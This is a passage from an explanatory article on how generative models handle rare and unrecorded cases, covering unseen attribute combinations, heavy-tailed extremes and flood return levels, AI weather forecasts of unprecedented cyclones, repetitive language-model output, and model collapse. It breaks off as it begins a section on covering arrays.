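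The choice of background is crucial. Many earlier methods used a model of all the training images in place of the empty scenes. In this example those images always contain one object, and the method then corresponds to the formula

p(x | object 1) × p(x | object 2) / p(x)

The formula gives zero for every scene with two objects, although it looks like ordinary conditional probability. Neither of the first two models gives such scenes any probability, and multiplication cannot turn a zero into a positive number, as with the clinic's empty cell in IPF. When Bradley and colleagues tried to combine many objects this way, the result often contained none.

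The conditions can also explain failures that would otherwise look arbitrary. Yellow objects combined well with blue, cyan and magenta ones, but not with red, green, brown or grey ones. Computers store colours as amounts of red, green and blue, and yellow objects differed from the grey background mainly in the amount of blue. The three colours that worked had about the same amount of blue as the background, so they and yellow affected different numbers in the image file.

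The clinic's bleed column does not meet the conditions, because drug A and condition B both affect it, but the formula still produces a number. Suppose 1% of patients with neither have a serious bleed, 3% of those on A alone, and 2% of those with B alone. Adding the scores is the same as multiplying the probabilities and dividing by the baseline, so the estimate for patients with both is 3% × 2% / 1%, or about 6%. If the two together carried a much higher risk, the formula would miss it, as would any method that works from the separate effects.

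These methods need somebody to name the concepts beforehand. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*. They search a trained model for typical images close to a single example of the new combination, then merge the relevant features of those images into a target for the generator. On withheld combinations of coloured digits and of facial features, this worked better than using the example alone or the nearest trained class. But it requires an example of the combination, so it could help the clinic only after the first patient with both A and B had appeared.

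### Combinations that nobody requested

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers asked the model for the withheld combination and scored the share of requests it fulfilled. Someone generating a million synthetic patients makes no such request, so whether a combination appears depends on the probability the model assigns to it. None of these scores measures that probability. A model could draw a blue triangle every time it is asked for one and still almost never produce one without being asked.

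*Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2018) tested GANs and VAEs that generated images without being told which combination of attributes to produce. The models mostly reproduced the combinations in their training images when there were about 20 of them, but also generated new ones when there were about 80. This fits the later finding that variety in the training set helps diffusion models produce new combinations.

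The same models also generated images that broke rules every training image followed. After training only on images with exactly three objects, they typically generated between two and five. When every training image showed a disc that was either 30% or 40% red, the most common result was a disc that was 35% red. Each training set had at least 100,000 images, so a small sample was not the cause. If scenes could contain only three objects, every image with four would be a structural zero, so these models can generate impossible combinations as well as ones the sample merely lacks.

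All these results come from small models and simple images. Okawa and colleagues compare their experiments to studies of mice, which can suggest ideas about people but not confirm them. Sethi and colleagues tested eight ready-made text-to-image models on similar tasks. None produced the requested size more often than chance, and the best drew the right number of objects 58% of the time. But those models had different training data and were tested differently, so the scores are not directly comparable.

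A more serious limit for anyone interested in rare cases is that the image experiments withhold only combinations that a program can draw. A model that fulfils every request therefore gets a perfect score, and the experiments cannot detect whether it would also produce combinations that don't occur in reality. The clinic's file has the same layout as Okawa and colleagues' first training set: some patients have neither A nor B, some have only A, and some have only B. A model that learned to make each change separately could probably produce a patient with both on request, even for the city where the combination is always fatal.

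## Events more extreme than any on record

Methods that only copy recorded values or generate values between them cannot produce a flood higher than any in the file. A neural network can go beyond the recorded range, as the image models did when they drew circles slightly larger than any in training. But how often it produces very large values depends heavily on its design.

The largest values of a distribution form its tail. On a bell curve, a value more than six standard deviations above the average is about 1.4 million times rarer than a value more than three standard deviations above it. In a heavy-tailed distribution, an event twice as large as an already huge one might be only four times rarer. Such distributions are common in finance, geology and epidemiology, where the rarest events often do the most damage.

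### Why Gaussian noise gives thin tails

A GAN's generator usually turns Gaussian noise, which is random numbers drawn from a bell curve, into a record. The function that does this is almost always Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is limited. Moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most L × d, where L is a fixed constant.

Suppose a generator turns a single standard normal noise number into a river's flow. The flow is 300 cubic metres per second when the noise is 0, and it changes by at most 100 for each unit of noise. A flow of 900 therefore requires noise at least 6 away from zero, which occurs about twice in a billion draws. A flow of 1,500 requires noise at least 12 away, which occurs less than once in 10^32 draws.

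Using more noise numbers doesn't help. Oriol and Miot (2021), in *On some theoretical limitations of Generative Adversarial Networks*, apply a classical theorem that holds for any number of them. In its standard form, it is

P(|output − average output| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−ε² / (2L²))

(The stricter exponent printed in the paper, −2ε²/L², can't be right, because a generator that outputs a single noise number unchanged violates it at ε = 1.) Oriol and Miot also prove that the output of such a generator cannot be heavy-tailed.

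In *Pareto GAN*, Huster, Cohen and colleagues (2021) analyze networks made of straight-line pieces, which include many common designs. Far enough from zero, such a network is a single straight line, so it stretches and shifts the tail of the input noise without changing the tail's shape. The shape of the output's tail therefore depends on the noise and the network's design, regardless of the training data.

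In one experiment, GANs were trained on data from two overlapping Cauchy distributions, which have very heavy tails. When the input noise came from a limited range, every value the GAN generated was between −15 and 15. With Gaussian noise, the tails of the output fell off much too fast. Training on the logarithms of the data and converting the output back, a common workaround, worked better but still produced too few extreme values.

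A network with a steep enough slope can match the recorded data closely, so a test on recorded values may not reveal the problem. Oriol and Miot's argument doesn't depend on how the network was trained, so it also applies to a VAE or diffusion model that uses Gaussian noise, if every step has a limited slope.

### Estimating a thousand-year flood

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates how often events larger than any on record will occur. Its central result here is the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem. Take all the values above a threshold and measure how far each exceeds it. For a broad class of distributions, these excesses follow a generalised Pareto distribution more and more closely as the threshold rises. The chance that an excess is larger than z is then

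S(z) = (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ)

or exp(−z/σ) if ξ is zero. The scale σ measures how large the excesses typically are, and the shape ξ determines how quickly large ones become rare. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. If ξ is negative, no value can exceed the threshold by more than σ/|ξ|. The bell curve has a ξ of zero.

Suppose a river gauge has recorded 80 separate floods above 500 cubic metres per second in 40 years, or two a year, and that they exceeded 500 by an average of 100. The N-year return level is the flow x that floods exceed once every N years on average. If u is the threshold and λ is the number of floods above it per year, then λ × S(x − u) = 1/N. Solving for x gives

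x = u + (σ/ξ) × ((λN)^ξ − 1)

Suppose the best estimate of ξ is 0.1. The average excess of a generalised Pareto distribution is σ/(1 − ξ), so σ is 90. The 1,000-year flood is then 500 + 900 × (2,000^0.1 − 1), or about 1,525 cubic metres per second. That is about 50% more than 995, the flow the river would be expected to reach once during the 40-year record.

This table repeats the calculation for two other values of ξ, adjusting σ so that the average excess stays at 100.

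| Shape ξ | 40-year flood | 100-year flood | 1,000-year flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 890 | 952 | 1,086 |
| 0.1 | 995 | 1,129 | 1,525 |
| 0.3 | 1,135 | 1,410 | 2,549 |

When ξ is estimated from 80 floods, its standard error is about 0.12, so a 95% confidence interval around 0.1 includes both of the other values. The largest 40-year estimate is 28% higher than the smallest, but the largest 1,000-year estimate is more than twice the smallest. If the town builds a flood wall for 1,525, floods will overtop it about once every 140 years if ξ is really 0.3, and practically never if ξ is −0.1.

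The theorem also describes what happens as the threshold becomes very high, and 500 may not be high enough. A higher threshold would leave fewer floods from which to estimate ξ. The calculation assumes that the same process causes recorded and unrecorded floods, so it would not cover a flood caused by a dam failing upstream, however many ordinary floods the gauge had recorded.

### Generators with a built-in tail

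Huster and colleagues' Pareto GAN replaces Gaussian noise with noise from a generalised Pareto distribution:

noise = (U^(−ξ) − 1) / ξ

U is a random number between 0 and 1. If ξ is 1, a U of 0.5 gives a noise value of 1, while a U of 0.001 gives 999. The network only stretches and shifts the tail, so the output has the same ξ as the noise unless the network imposes an upper limit. If a table's columns have different tails, the program raises each column to its own power.

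The Pareto GAN paper estimated ξ from less than 10% of each dataset and tested the GANs on most of the rest, so the test data could include more extreme values than the training data. The datasets were the pauses between keystrokes, visits to Wikipedia pages, links in a social network and changes in share prices. Pareto GAN matched the tails best on all four. On the keystrokes, its tail error was 21.1, compared with 41.0 for the GAN trained on logarithms and 59.5 for the one with Gaussian noise.

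Besides heavy-tailed noise, Pareto GAN needed a different measure of the distance between real and generated data. Two common measures become infinite when the tails are heavy enough, which makes training unstable, so Huster and colleagues based theirs on a root of the distance between records. In a test with 1,000 columns, Pareto GAN's average tail error was 28 with this change and 197 without it, compared with 132 for the GAN with Gaussian noise.

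The survey *Beyond the Norm* (Gu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) describes several other ways to build in assumptions about extremes:

- ExGAN scores how extreme each record is and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to those scores. The user can then request, for example, a rainfall map of a chosen rarity.
- EV-GAN trains the network on a transformed version of the tail that stays within limits, then reverses the transformation.
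- Tail-GAN trains directly on two measures of large financial losses.
- evtGAN combines extreme value theory with an image-generating network to model extremes that affect neighbouring places together.

ExtVAE, also in the survey, separates the size of an event from its pattern. If two rivers have flows of 3,000 and 1,000, the size is 4,000 and the pattern is 75% to 25%. One VAE generates sizes from a heavy-tailed distribution and another generates patterns, so the program can combine a familiar pattern with a size that was never recorded. This assumes that among the very largest floods, the pattern no longer depends on the size, which would be wrong if the biggest storms always hit one valley.

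Some tests of these generators are easier than they sound. The rainfall benchmark that Gu and colleagues describe tests ExGAN on days wetter than 95% of the training days. One training day in 20 is that wet, so a good score doesn't show that ExGAN can generate a day wetter than any on record.

None of these generators would make the estimate of ξ from the 80 floods any more certain.

### Removing the strongest storms from training

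Extreme value theory estimates how often a flow or wind speed will be exceeded, but does not model the causes. A weather model might do better if it learned from ordinary storms how pressure, wind and heat affect each other, because the same physics applies to stronger storms. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

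The study used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the world's weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to forecast the next six hours, and so on. It was trained on data for 1979 to 2015 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The study measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms.

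One version of the training data left out every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the strongest three. A control version kept those cyclones and left out a random quarter of the data. Two more versions left out strong cyclones from only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific. Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each version and five on the full data, then tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

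The controls and the networks trained on the full data forecast these cyclones fairly well, though their forecasts were somewhat too weak. The networks trained without strong cyclones failed. Their forecast pressures barely fell below 980 hPa, while a Category 5 cyclone in this data is below 970 hPa. When a forecast started with a cyclone already stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken. A few of their forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable and about to break down.

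The training data still included pressures that low, in storms outside the tropics. Those storms get their energy from a different process, and their winds are less closely linked to the central pressure. Having such low pressures in the data was therefore not enough for the networks to forecast strong tropical cyclones.

Networks whose training data lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean basin did much better than those trained without any strong cyclones. They forecast that every tested cyclone in that basin would intensify, and for many they predicted pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific cyclones, the networks missing that basin's strong cyclones were about as accurate as those trained on the full data. They only had to combine a familiar strength with a new location, while the networks trained without any strong cyclones had to extrapolate. Combining strength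 and location was still harder than switching a label, because an ocean's geography affects the weather data in ways the networks could have learned to rely on.

The failure did not show up in overall accuracy scores. The networks trained without strong cyclones forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strongest cyclones as well as the other networks did.

Adding a physical rule might not have fixed this. Around a real cyclone, the inward pull of the low pressure roughly balances the outward effects of rotation. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, forecasts from the networks trained on all the data broke this balance about as badly as forecasts from those trained without strong cyclones. Sun and colleagues conclude that the missing examples were the main cause of the failure.

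The researchers tested only one model and one kind of event because training each network took about a week on four high-end processors. They expect similar limits in other AI weather models, including emulators, which generate many years of synthetic weather. If an emulator cannot learn about the strongest storms from weaker ones, its estimates of how often the strongest storms occur will still be limited by the short record it was trained on, however many years it simulates.

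### Steering ordinary hurricanes towards an unrecorded outcome

Researchers can search for the conditions that would cause an extreme storm instead of waiting for a model to produce one. In October 2012, Hurricane Sandy turned west and hit the US East Coast, a turn unique in the historical record. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) looked for small changes to the weather that would have made other hurricanes do the same.

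They used NeuralGCM, which solves the equations of atmospheric motion and adds corrections from a neural network trained on ERA5. The program can calculate how a small change to each starting value would affect the weather days later. This makes it possible to adjust millions of starting values together in the direction that brings the storm closer to the target. The search minimizes

J = (forecast − target)² + a × (average squared change to the starting weather) + b × (average squared change in the first hour)

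The forecast and target are for air pressure near Sandy's landfall, expressed as the height of a pressure surface. The second term keeps the starting weather close to what happened, and the third prevents the search from relying on unrealistic noise that fades within hours. The program repeats the forecast and adjustment 1,000 times.

Hurricane Fiona moved north to Nova Scotia in September 2022. In the forecast with altered starting weather, it turned sharply west towards the mid-Atlantic coast and its central pressure reached 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. Most of the difference came from a dip in the jet stream, which moved slightly west and merged with the hurricane. When Hakim and Agrawal kept only the changes outside the hurricane, the storm still reached 954 hPa near the coast. When they kept only the changes to the hurricane itself, it behaved much as in the original forecast.

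The same settings worked for four other hurricanes that had stayed offshore. The table shows the lowest pressure at the end of each forecast.

| Hurricane | Original forecast | Altered forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Fiona (2022) | 976 hPa | 919 hPa |
| Lee (2023) | 985 hPa | 929 hPa |
| Humberto (2019) | 984 hPa | 936 hPa |
| Maria (2017) | 989 hPa | 930 hPa |
| Gonzalo (2014) | 986 hPa | 922 hPa |

How extreme the storm becomes depends partly on the penalty for changing the starting weather, and Hakim and Agrawal acknowledge that this penalty is arbitrary. Multiplying it by five raises Fiona's pressure to about 940 hPa, the same as Sandy's, and removing it lowers the pressure to 896 hPa.

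The search also doesn't show how probable the altered storm is. Hakim and Agrawal made 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size, and none came close to the altered Fiona. By the rule of three, fewer than about 0.3% of such changes would produce it, but real weather doesn't vary the way these changes do. The altered forecast also needed air in the jet-stream dip to reach −22°C, and the record low for that time of year at a nearby weather station was −21°C. The storm therefore depends on a second event that is as extreme as any on record, or slightly more.

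The most serious weakness is the coarse grid. Each cell is about 300 kilometres wide at the equator, so the model cannot represent the core of a hurricane. Its original forecast put Fiona's pressure at 976 to 990 hPa, while the real figure was about 930 to 935. Changes to the jet stream may have mattered most because there was so little of the hurricane in the model to change. Versions with finer grids produced similar storms at 927 and 929 hPa, but Hakim and Agrawal have not yet tested the result in a detailed traditional model.

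### How current models handle strong storms

FourCastNet dates from 2022, and newer weather models produce a range of possible forecasts. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared three of these newer models with the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF on 178 cyclones.

The newer models were better at predicting where a storm would go. For about 90% of the 41 scored cyclones from 2025, FGN, a Google DeepMind model, gave the true location a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did. GenCast, another DeepMind model, did so for 78%. FGN had the best location scores in every storm category except Category 3, where GenCast was slightly ahead.

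FGN and GenCast still underestimated peak cyclone winds in forecasts up to several days ahead. Both were trained first on ERA5, which underestimates these winds, and then on ECMWF data with stronger winds. The storms they forecast remained closer in strength to those in ERA5 than to those in the ECMWF data. An event can therefore look unprecedented because the source sample recorded earlier ones as too weak. The models' forecast ranges were also often too narrow, so the actual wind fell outside them more often than it should have.

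The models preserved the general relationship between wind and pressure. The rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and its lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the ECMWF data. This doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues' finding that FourCastNet's cyclones were out of balance. A rank correlation shows only that storms with lower pressure tend to have stronger winds, not that the winds are the right strength or in the right place.

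Chalumeau and colleagues did not withhold strong cyclones from training, so these results do not show that the newer models can extrapolate. They cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that physics-based models were better at forecasting record-breaking weather. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, an earlier AI model, predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall but did poorly on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

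### Getting both a mechanism and a frequency

A statistician can estimate how often a flood larger than any on record would occur by making an assumption about the tail of the distribution, without knowing how the water would get there. Hakim and Agrawal used the laws of motion to show how a storm could develop, but not how often it would occur. Rare-event sampling is meant to show both, by running a physics-based climate model many times and concentrating on the runs that are heading towards an extreme.

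Suppose a program starts 1,000 simulated summers, each with a probability weight of one-thousandth. Partway through, it replaces a run that is becoming unusually hot with two slightly different copies, each with half the weight. It drops some cooler runs and transfers their weight to similar runs that remain. After several rounds, many of the runs contain extreme heatwaves, and the sum of those runs' weights estimates how often such a heatwave occurs in the model's climate.

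The program needs a quick prediction of which runs are worth copying, and Sun and colleagues suggest using a fast AI model to make it. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) pairs an AI emulator with a physics-based climate model in this way. With proper weighting, a poor prediction makes the search less efficient but doesn't produce impossible heatwaves, because the physics-based model still simulates the weather. Sun and colleagues also propose adding the resulting storms to an AI model's training data, so that the model can produce such storms without extrapolating.

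The frequencies depend on the accuracy of the physical model, and a coarse grid or a wrong assumption about clouds would affect every run. Many fields lack even an imperfect model of this kind. If the clinic wanted records of patients on twice the highest dose of drug A in its file, a generalised Pareto distribution could estimate how often doctors would prescribe that much. But whether those patients would bleed depends on how the body handles the drug at that dose, so the clinic would need evidence from outside its file to fill in the bleeding column.

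## Language models as a source of rare cases

A generator fitted only to the clinic's file has no example of a patient who takes drug A and has condition B. A language model can also draw on its pretraining, in which its developer trained it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. That text may include a case report about such a patient. Or it may only cover the drug and the condition separately, for example in a textbook's account of drug A and a forum where people with B describe their symptoms.

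A combination can therefore be missing from the source sample and still be present in the generator's other training data. But how often text mentions a combination is a poor guide to how common it is, because doctors mostly write case reports about patients who surprised them. Novels and mistaken forum posts also describe combinations that are impossible in real patients.

### Prompting, seeding and fine-tuning

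The simplest way to get records from a language model is to prompt it with a description of the records wanted. Seeding adds a few real records to the prompt as examples. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on the user's own records. In the Korean survey test, the fine-tuned GPT-2 covered far more people than the seeded GPT-4o.

Even fine-tuning may not teach a model a rare record. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about a thousand questions and answers. They included one implausible food metaphor, such as "time is a sandwich", for each of five topics. They then asked the model for 100 metaphors per topic, using the same wording as in the training data.

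None of the food metaphors became common in the model's answers, and 48% of the answers about time still compared it to a river. When the added metaphor was one the model already tended to use, that metaphor's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. The model learned the implausible metaphor for time only when the training data contained five to seven copies of it.

This result comes from one model and a handful of metaphors. But if the same is true of patient records, the output might not reflect a patient who doesn't fit the patterns the model learned in pretraining, even though she is in the source sample.

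### More combinations than a corpus can contain

If a language model describes a patient with both A and B, the clinic can't tell whether the model combined them itself or repeated a case report. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by testing so many combinations that the training text could not contain them all. It lists 101 language skills, such as using a metaphor or a red herring, and 100 topics, such as sewing and duelling. A program picks k skills and a topic at random, and the model must write a few sentences on the topic that show all k skills.

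The strictest version leaves out the 17 most common skills. The remaining 84 allow 30,872,016 sets of five, or about 3.1 billion combinations when each set is paired with one of the 100 topics. With six skills, there are about 41 billion.

These counts are not enough by themselves, because a training corpus can also contain tens of billions of sentences. The argument also needs an estimate of how rarely one piece of text shows all the skills. If skills and topics occur independently, the share of combinations that appear in the corpus is at most

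pₛᵏ × pₜ × L

where pₛ is the average share of text pieces that show a given skill, pₜ is the average share on a given topic, and L is the number of pieces. Yu and colleagues put these at no more than 0.0144, 0.0022 and 50 billion. The corpus could then contain at most about 7% of the five-skill combinations and 0.1% of the six-skill ones.

The table shows how often three models from 2023 got full marks on the strictest version, counting the best of three attempts.

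| Skills combined | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 40% | 22% |
| 3 | 66% | 4% | 0% |
| 4 | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 12% | 0% | Not tested |
| 6 | 8% | Not tested | Not tested |

Even if GPT-4 succeeded on every five-skill combination in the corpus, those would account for only 7 percentage points of its 12% success rate, so at least about 40% of its successes must have been combinations absent from the corpus. For six skills, the figure is almost 99%.

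The five-skill result is weak because it depends on only about five successes. Yu and colleagues tested 100 random combinations at each level, and only about 39 of the five-skill ones should have been free of common skills. GPT-4's 12% of those is about five, too few to rule out a true rate below 7%. The six-skill result depends on only about three successes, but 8% is so far above 0.1% that the small count matters less.

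The independence assumption is a bigger problem for combinations of six skills, because Yu and colleagues checked it only for pairs. Speeches and debates may use many of these skills at once. If that made passages with six skills 100 times more common than the formula predicts, the corpus could contain about 10% of the combinations, and GPT-4's 8% would not show that it produced any the corpus lacks. The estimates are also based on RedPajama, an open collection of text, because GPT-4's training data is secret.

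Even if GPT-4 did recombine skills, the test shows only that it could write a sensible passage. A story about a duel can get full marks even if the duel could not have happened, but a synthetic patient also has to be medically possible.

Later work distinguishes recombining known skills from using new ones. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) fine-tuned models on texts with one to three skills, then tested them with four or five skills and with skills left out of the fine-tuning. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on basic skills did not transfer strongly to harder tasks that also required unfamiliar skills.

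Models can also fail to combine skills they have already learned. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) taught two small Qwen models separate operations. The median success rate was above 95% when an operation was paired with the same learned version of its partner as in training. When that version was replaced with one learned in a separate run, the median fell to 12.7% in one model and 0.5% in the other.

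Researchers still use Skill-Mix. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) ran it on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with GPT-5 as the grader. Results from models this small don't show how many skills the largest current models can combine.

### Why repeated requests return the typical case

Skill-Mix, like most of the image experiments, tests only combinations that someone has asked for. When language models have more freedom, they tend to repeat themselves. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real users' queries, such as a motto for a social media page. They collected 50 responses from each model to each request and converted them into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For the 25 models reported in detail, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of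 cases, where 1 means identical. Responses from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, while random pairs of responses to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs are too easy a comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and vocabulary. They looked at pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8, compared with at least 61% of the pairs in the original study, so some of the sameness remains under the stricter comparison.

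In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoided embeddings by asking for one-word answers. Parikh gave each of 105 models 96 prompts, eight times each. One prompt asked for any word, and the rest asked for a member of a category, such as a tree or a tool. "Oak" made up 95% of the tree answers, and for 28 of the prompts a single word made up at least 80% of the answers.

People's answers vary more than the models'. In 20 categories with comparable data, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. The people were mostly American students from around 2004. Each listed several examples, but only the first is counted here. For fruit, 14% of them gave "orange" first, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were "orange". A random sample of 100 of the models' fruit answers would have only about a 30% chance of including it.

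The models did not reproduce the frequencies of words in ordinary text either. The top answer's share averaged 63%, but it would have averaged 12% if the models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to how common each word is. So even if patients with A and B appeared in the pretraining text at the right rate, they might not appear at that rate in the model's output.

Using several models adds less variety than the differences between them suggest, because much of the difference is in how they phrase and format an answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared models released between 2024 and 2026 on 25 measures of meaning, wording and layout. Each model's responses to the same request became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. In Parikh's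 test, models that avoided the favourite answer usually gave the same second choice. For example, "mustard" made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup.

Each new conversation with a language model starts from the same probabilities, so repeating a request doesn't make cases the model hasn't produced yet more likely. A case with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes 1,000 requests on average to appear.

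Sampling settings can also rule out a rare combination completely. Jiang and colleagues' main test used top-p sampling with a limit of 0.9. At each step, the program chooses only from the most likely tokens, taking just enough of them for their probabilities to total at least 0.9. If "oak" has a probability of 0.95, no other tree can appear at that step. Higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more likely, but they also tend to make the text incoherent.

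Training after pretraining makes language models give typical answers more often. Parikh tested OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with published versions from each training stage. The pretrained version gave the 105 models' most common answer 23% of the time. This rose to 54% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example requests and answers, and changed little in later stages. The pretrained version already ranked that answer first among the leading answers in 68% of categories, and fine-tuning did not raise that share. Fortier and colleagues likewise conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies preferences from pretraining. The model can still produce the rarer answers after fine-tuning, but it seldom does.

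### What listing attributes changes

Language models asked for something unusual mostly give the same few answers. When Parikh asked an earlier set of 44 models for an unusual fruit, the answers included 12 different fruits, compared with 4 when the request was simply for a fruit. But 44% of the answers to the request for an unusual fruit were durian, and the top three fruits made up 84%.

Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

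Asking for several answers at once may work better. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and some responses gave a list. Of the 37 things the models compared time to, 26 appeared only in those lists.

Putting the attributes in the prompt, as Skill-Mix does, is more reliable. If the clinic's program asks for "a 70-year-old woman who takes drug A and has condition B", every response that follows the request contains the combination, however unlikely it would be otherwise. The variety then comes from the program's list of attributes rather than the model.

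How often the combination appears also depends on the program that writes the requests. A program that chooses yes or no for A and B at random, with equal chances, will request both for a quarter of its patients. If A and B are independent in real patients, only 0.06% of them have both.

Listing attributes doesn't help with anything the prompt leaves out. The model still fills in the patient's job, symptoms and outcome, and its answers may be as repetitive as the durians. It may also leave out part of a long request, as GPT-4 often did when Skill-Mix prompts required six skills. If rare combinations fail more often and the program discards the failures, the finished dataset will contain fewer of them than the program requested.

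### Finding the unusual parts of a fine-tuning dataset

Sometimes nobody can search a dataset directly for rare cases, because the records are confidential or too numerous. In *What's New in My Data?*, Isonuma and Titov (2024) tried to find such cases by generating text from a model fine-tuned on the data. One of their datasets mixed familiar text with Wikipedia articles in ten languages that were largely absent from pretraining, with each language making up 1% of the data. Another included toxic text about ten minority groups, with 10 examples per group among 100,000.

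Their method, contrastive generation, compares the fine-tuned model with the original pretrained one. It scores a text x by

log p(x | fine-tuned model) − log p(x | pretrained model)

and favours texts with high scores, which are those that fine-tuning made more likely. To avoid nonsense, it excludes any token with less than 1% of the probability of the fine-tuned model's top choice. An iterative version also trains the pretrained model on each new text, which lowers the scores of similar texts and pushes the search elsewhere.

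The table shows what each method found in 100 generated texts, averaged over four runs.

| Method | Non-English texts | Languages found (of 10) | Toxic texts | Groups found (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 28 | 6.5 | 33 | 9.3 |
| Contrastive | 99 | 5.5 | 78 | 7.5 |
| Iterative contrastive | 18 | 8.2 | 35 | 8.3 |

About three in ten of the texts from direct sampling were novel, although Isonuma and Titov present these novelties as hard to find that way. Direct sampling also found more of the minority groups than either contrastive method. The basic contrastive method produced many more novel texts, but they were repetitive. Its 99 non-English texts missed some of the ten languages, which would almost certainly not have happened if the texts had been spread evenly. The iterative version found the most languages, but an analyst would have to read more familiar text to find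 them.

None of these methods gives reliable frequencies. Toxic examples made up 0.1% of the fine-tuning data but 33% of the directly sampled texts, although some of those toxic texts may reflect the pretraining data. Contrastive generation also targets what fine-tuning added, so it does not help find a combination that the fine-tuning data lacks.

### Losing rare cases when models train on their own output

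When a developer trains a new model on an older model's output, that output becomes part of the new model's source sample. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that repeating this process makes rare events disappear, a problem known as model collapse. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), the tails of the distribution disappear first, and later the output narrows until it no longer reflects the variety of the original data.

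Chance alone can cause the first stage. Suppose one of the clinic's 1,000 patients has a rare disorder, and each generation of data consists of 1,000 random draws from the generation before. There is a 37% chance that the first generation will not include this patient, in which case no later generation can include her either. The chance that the disorder has disappeared rises to about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. A generator that produces too many typical records would probably lose it sooner.

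The usual reply is that developers can keep the original data. Suppose each generation adds 1,000 synthetic records to a growing pool that still includes the real ones. The disorder can't disappear from the pool, and each new batch changes its share less than the one before. The share settles at a random level with an average of 0.1% and a standard deviation of about 0.08 percentage points. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites several studies in which accumulating real and synthetic data prevented complete collapse. It contrasts them with fixed-budget training, in which each model gets set amounts of fresh real data and its predecessor's output, so the pool never grows.

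Researchers still disagree about how much real data is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, argues that even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference. *Context Collapse* cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model's performance from improving. Both claims can be true, because a model can avoid complete collapse and still stop improving as its training set grows.

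A small amount of fresh data may not be enough to preserve the distribution. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), errors kept accumulating over generations when 10% of each training set was fresh real data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that stability also depends on how good the first model was and how the size of the training set changes. There is much less dispute about training on synthetic data alone, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says makes collapse inevitable.

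Keeping the clinic's real records would protect the patient with the rare disorder, but it would not add one with both A and B. If the clinic rejects every generated patient who looks unlike those in its records, it may reject one with both A and B, even if the language model based her on a real case report. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, prove that selecting synthetic records by comparing them with an incomplete local dataset speeds up the loss of rare cases. They reduced the loss of variety by building a shared reference from several institutions' data without pooling the raw records.

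## Stress tests built by listing combinations

A tester who needs a rare case can draw synthetic records until one turns up, or describe the case and have the generator build it. If the generator produces the case at its real rate of one in a million, the tester needs about three million independent draws for a 95% chance of getting it at least once, because the chance that n draws all miss it is (1 − 0.000001)^n. At a tenth of that rate, the tester needs about 30 million draws, and if the generator never produces the case, no number is enough. A tester who describes the case gets it in the first record, provided the generator can carry out the request.

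The tester then has to decide which cases to name, and even a short list of factors allows far too many.

### Covering every pair in 24 tests

A covering array is a small set of tests in which every combination of any t factors' values appears at least once. Three factors with two values each have eight full combinations, but four tests cover every pair of values:

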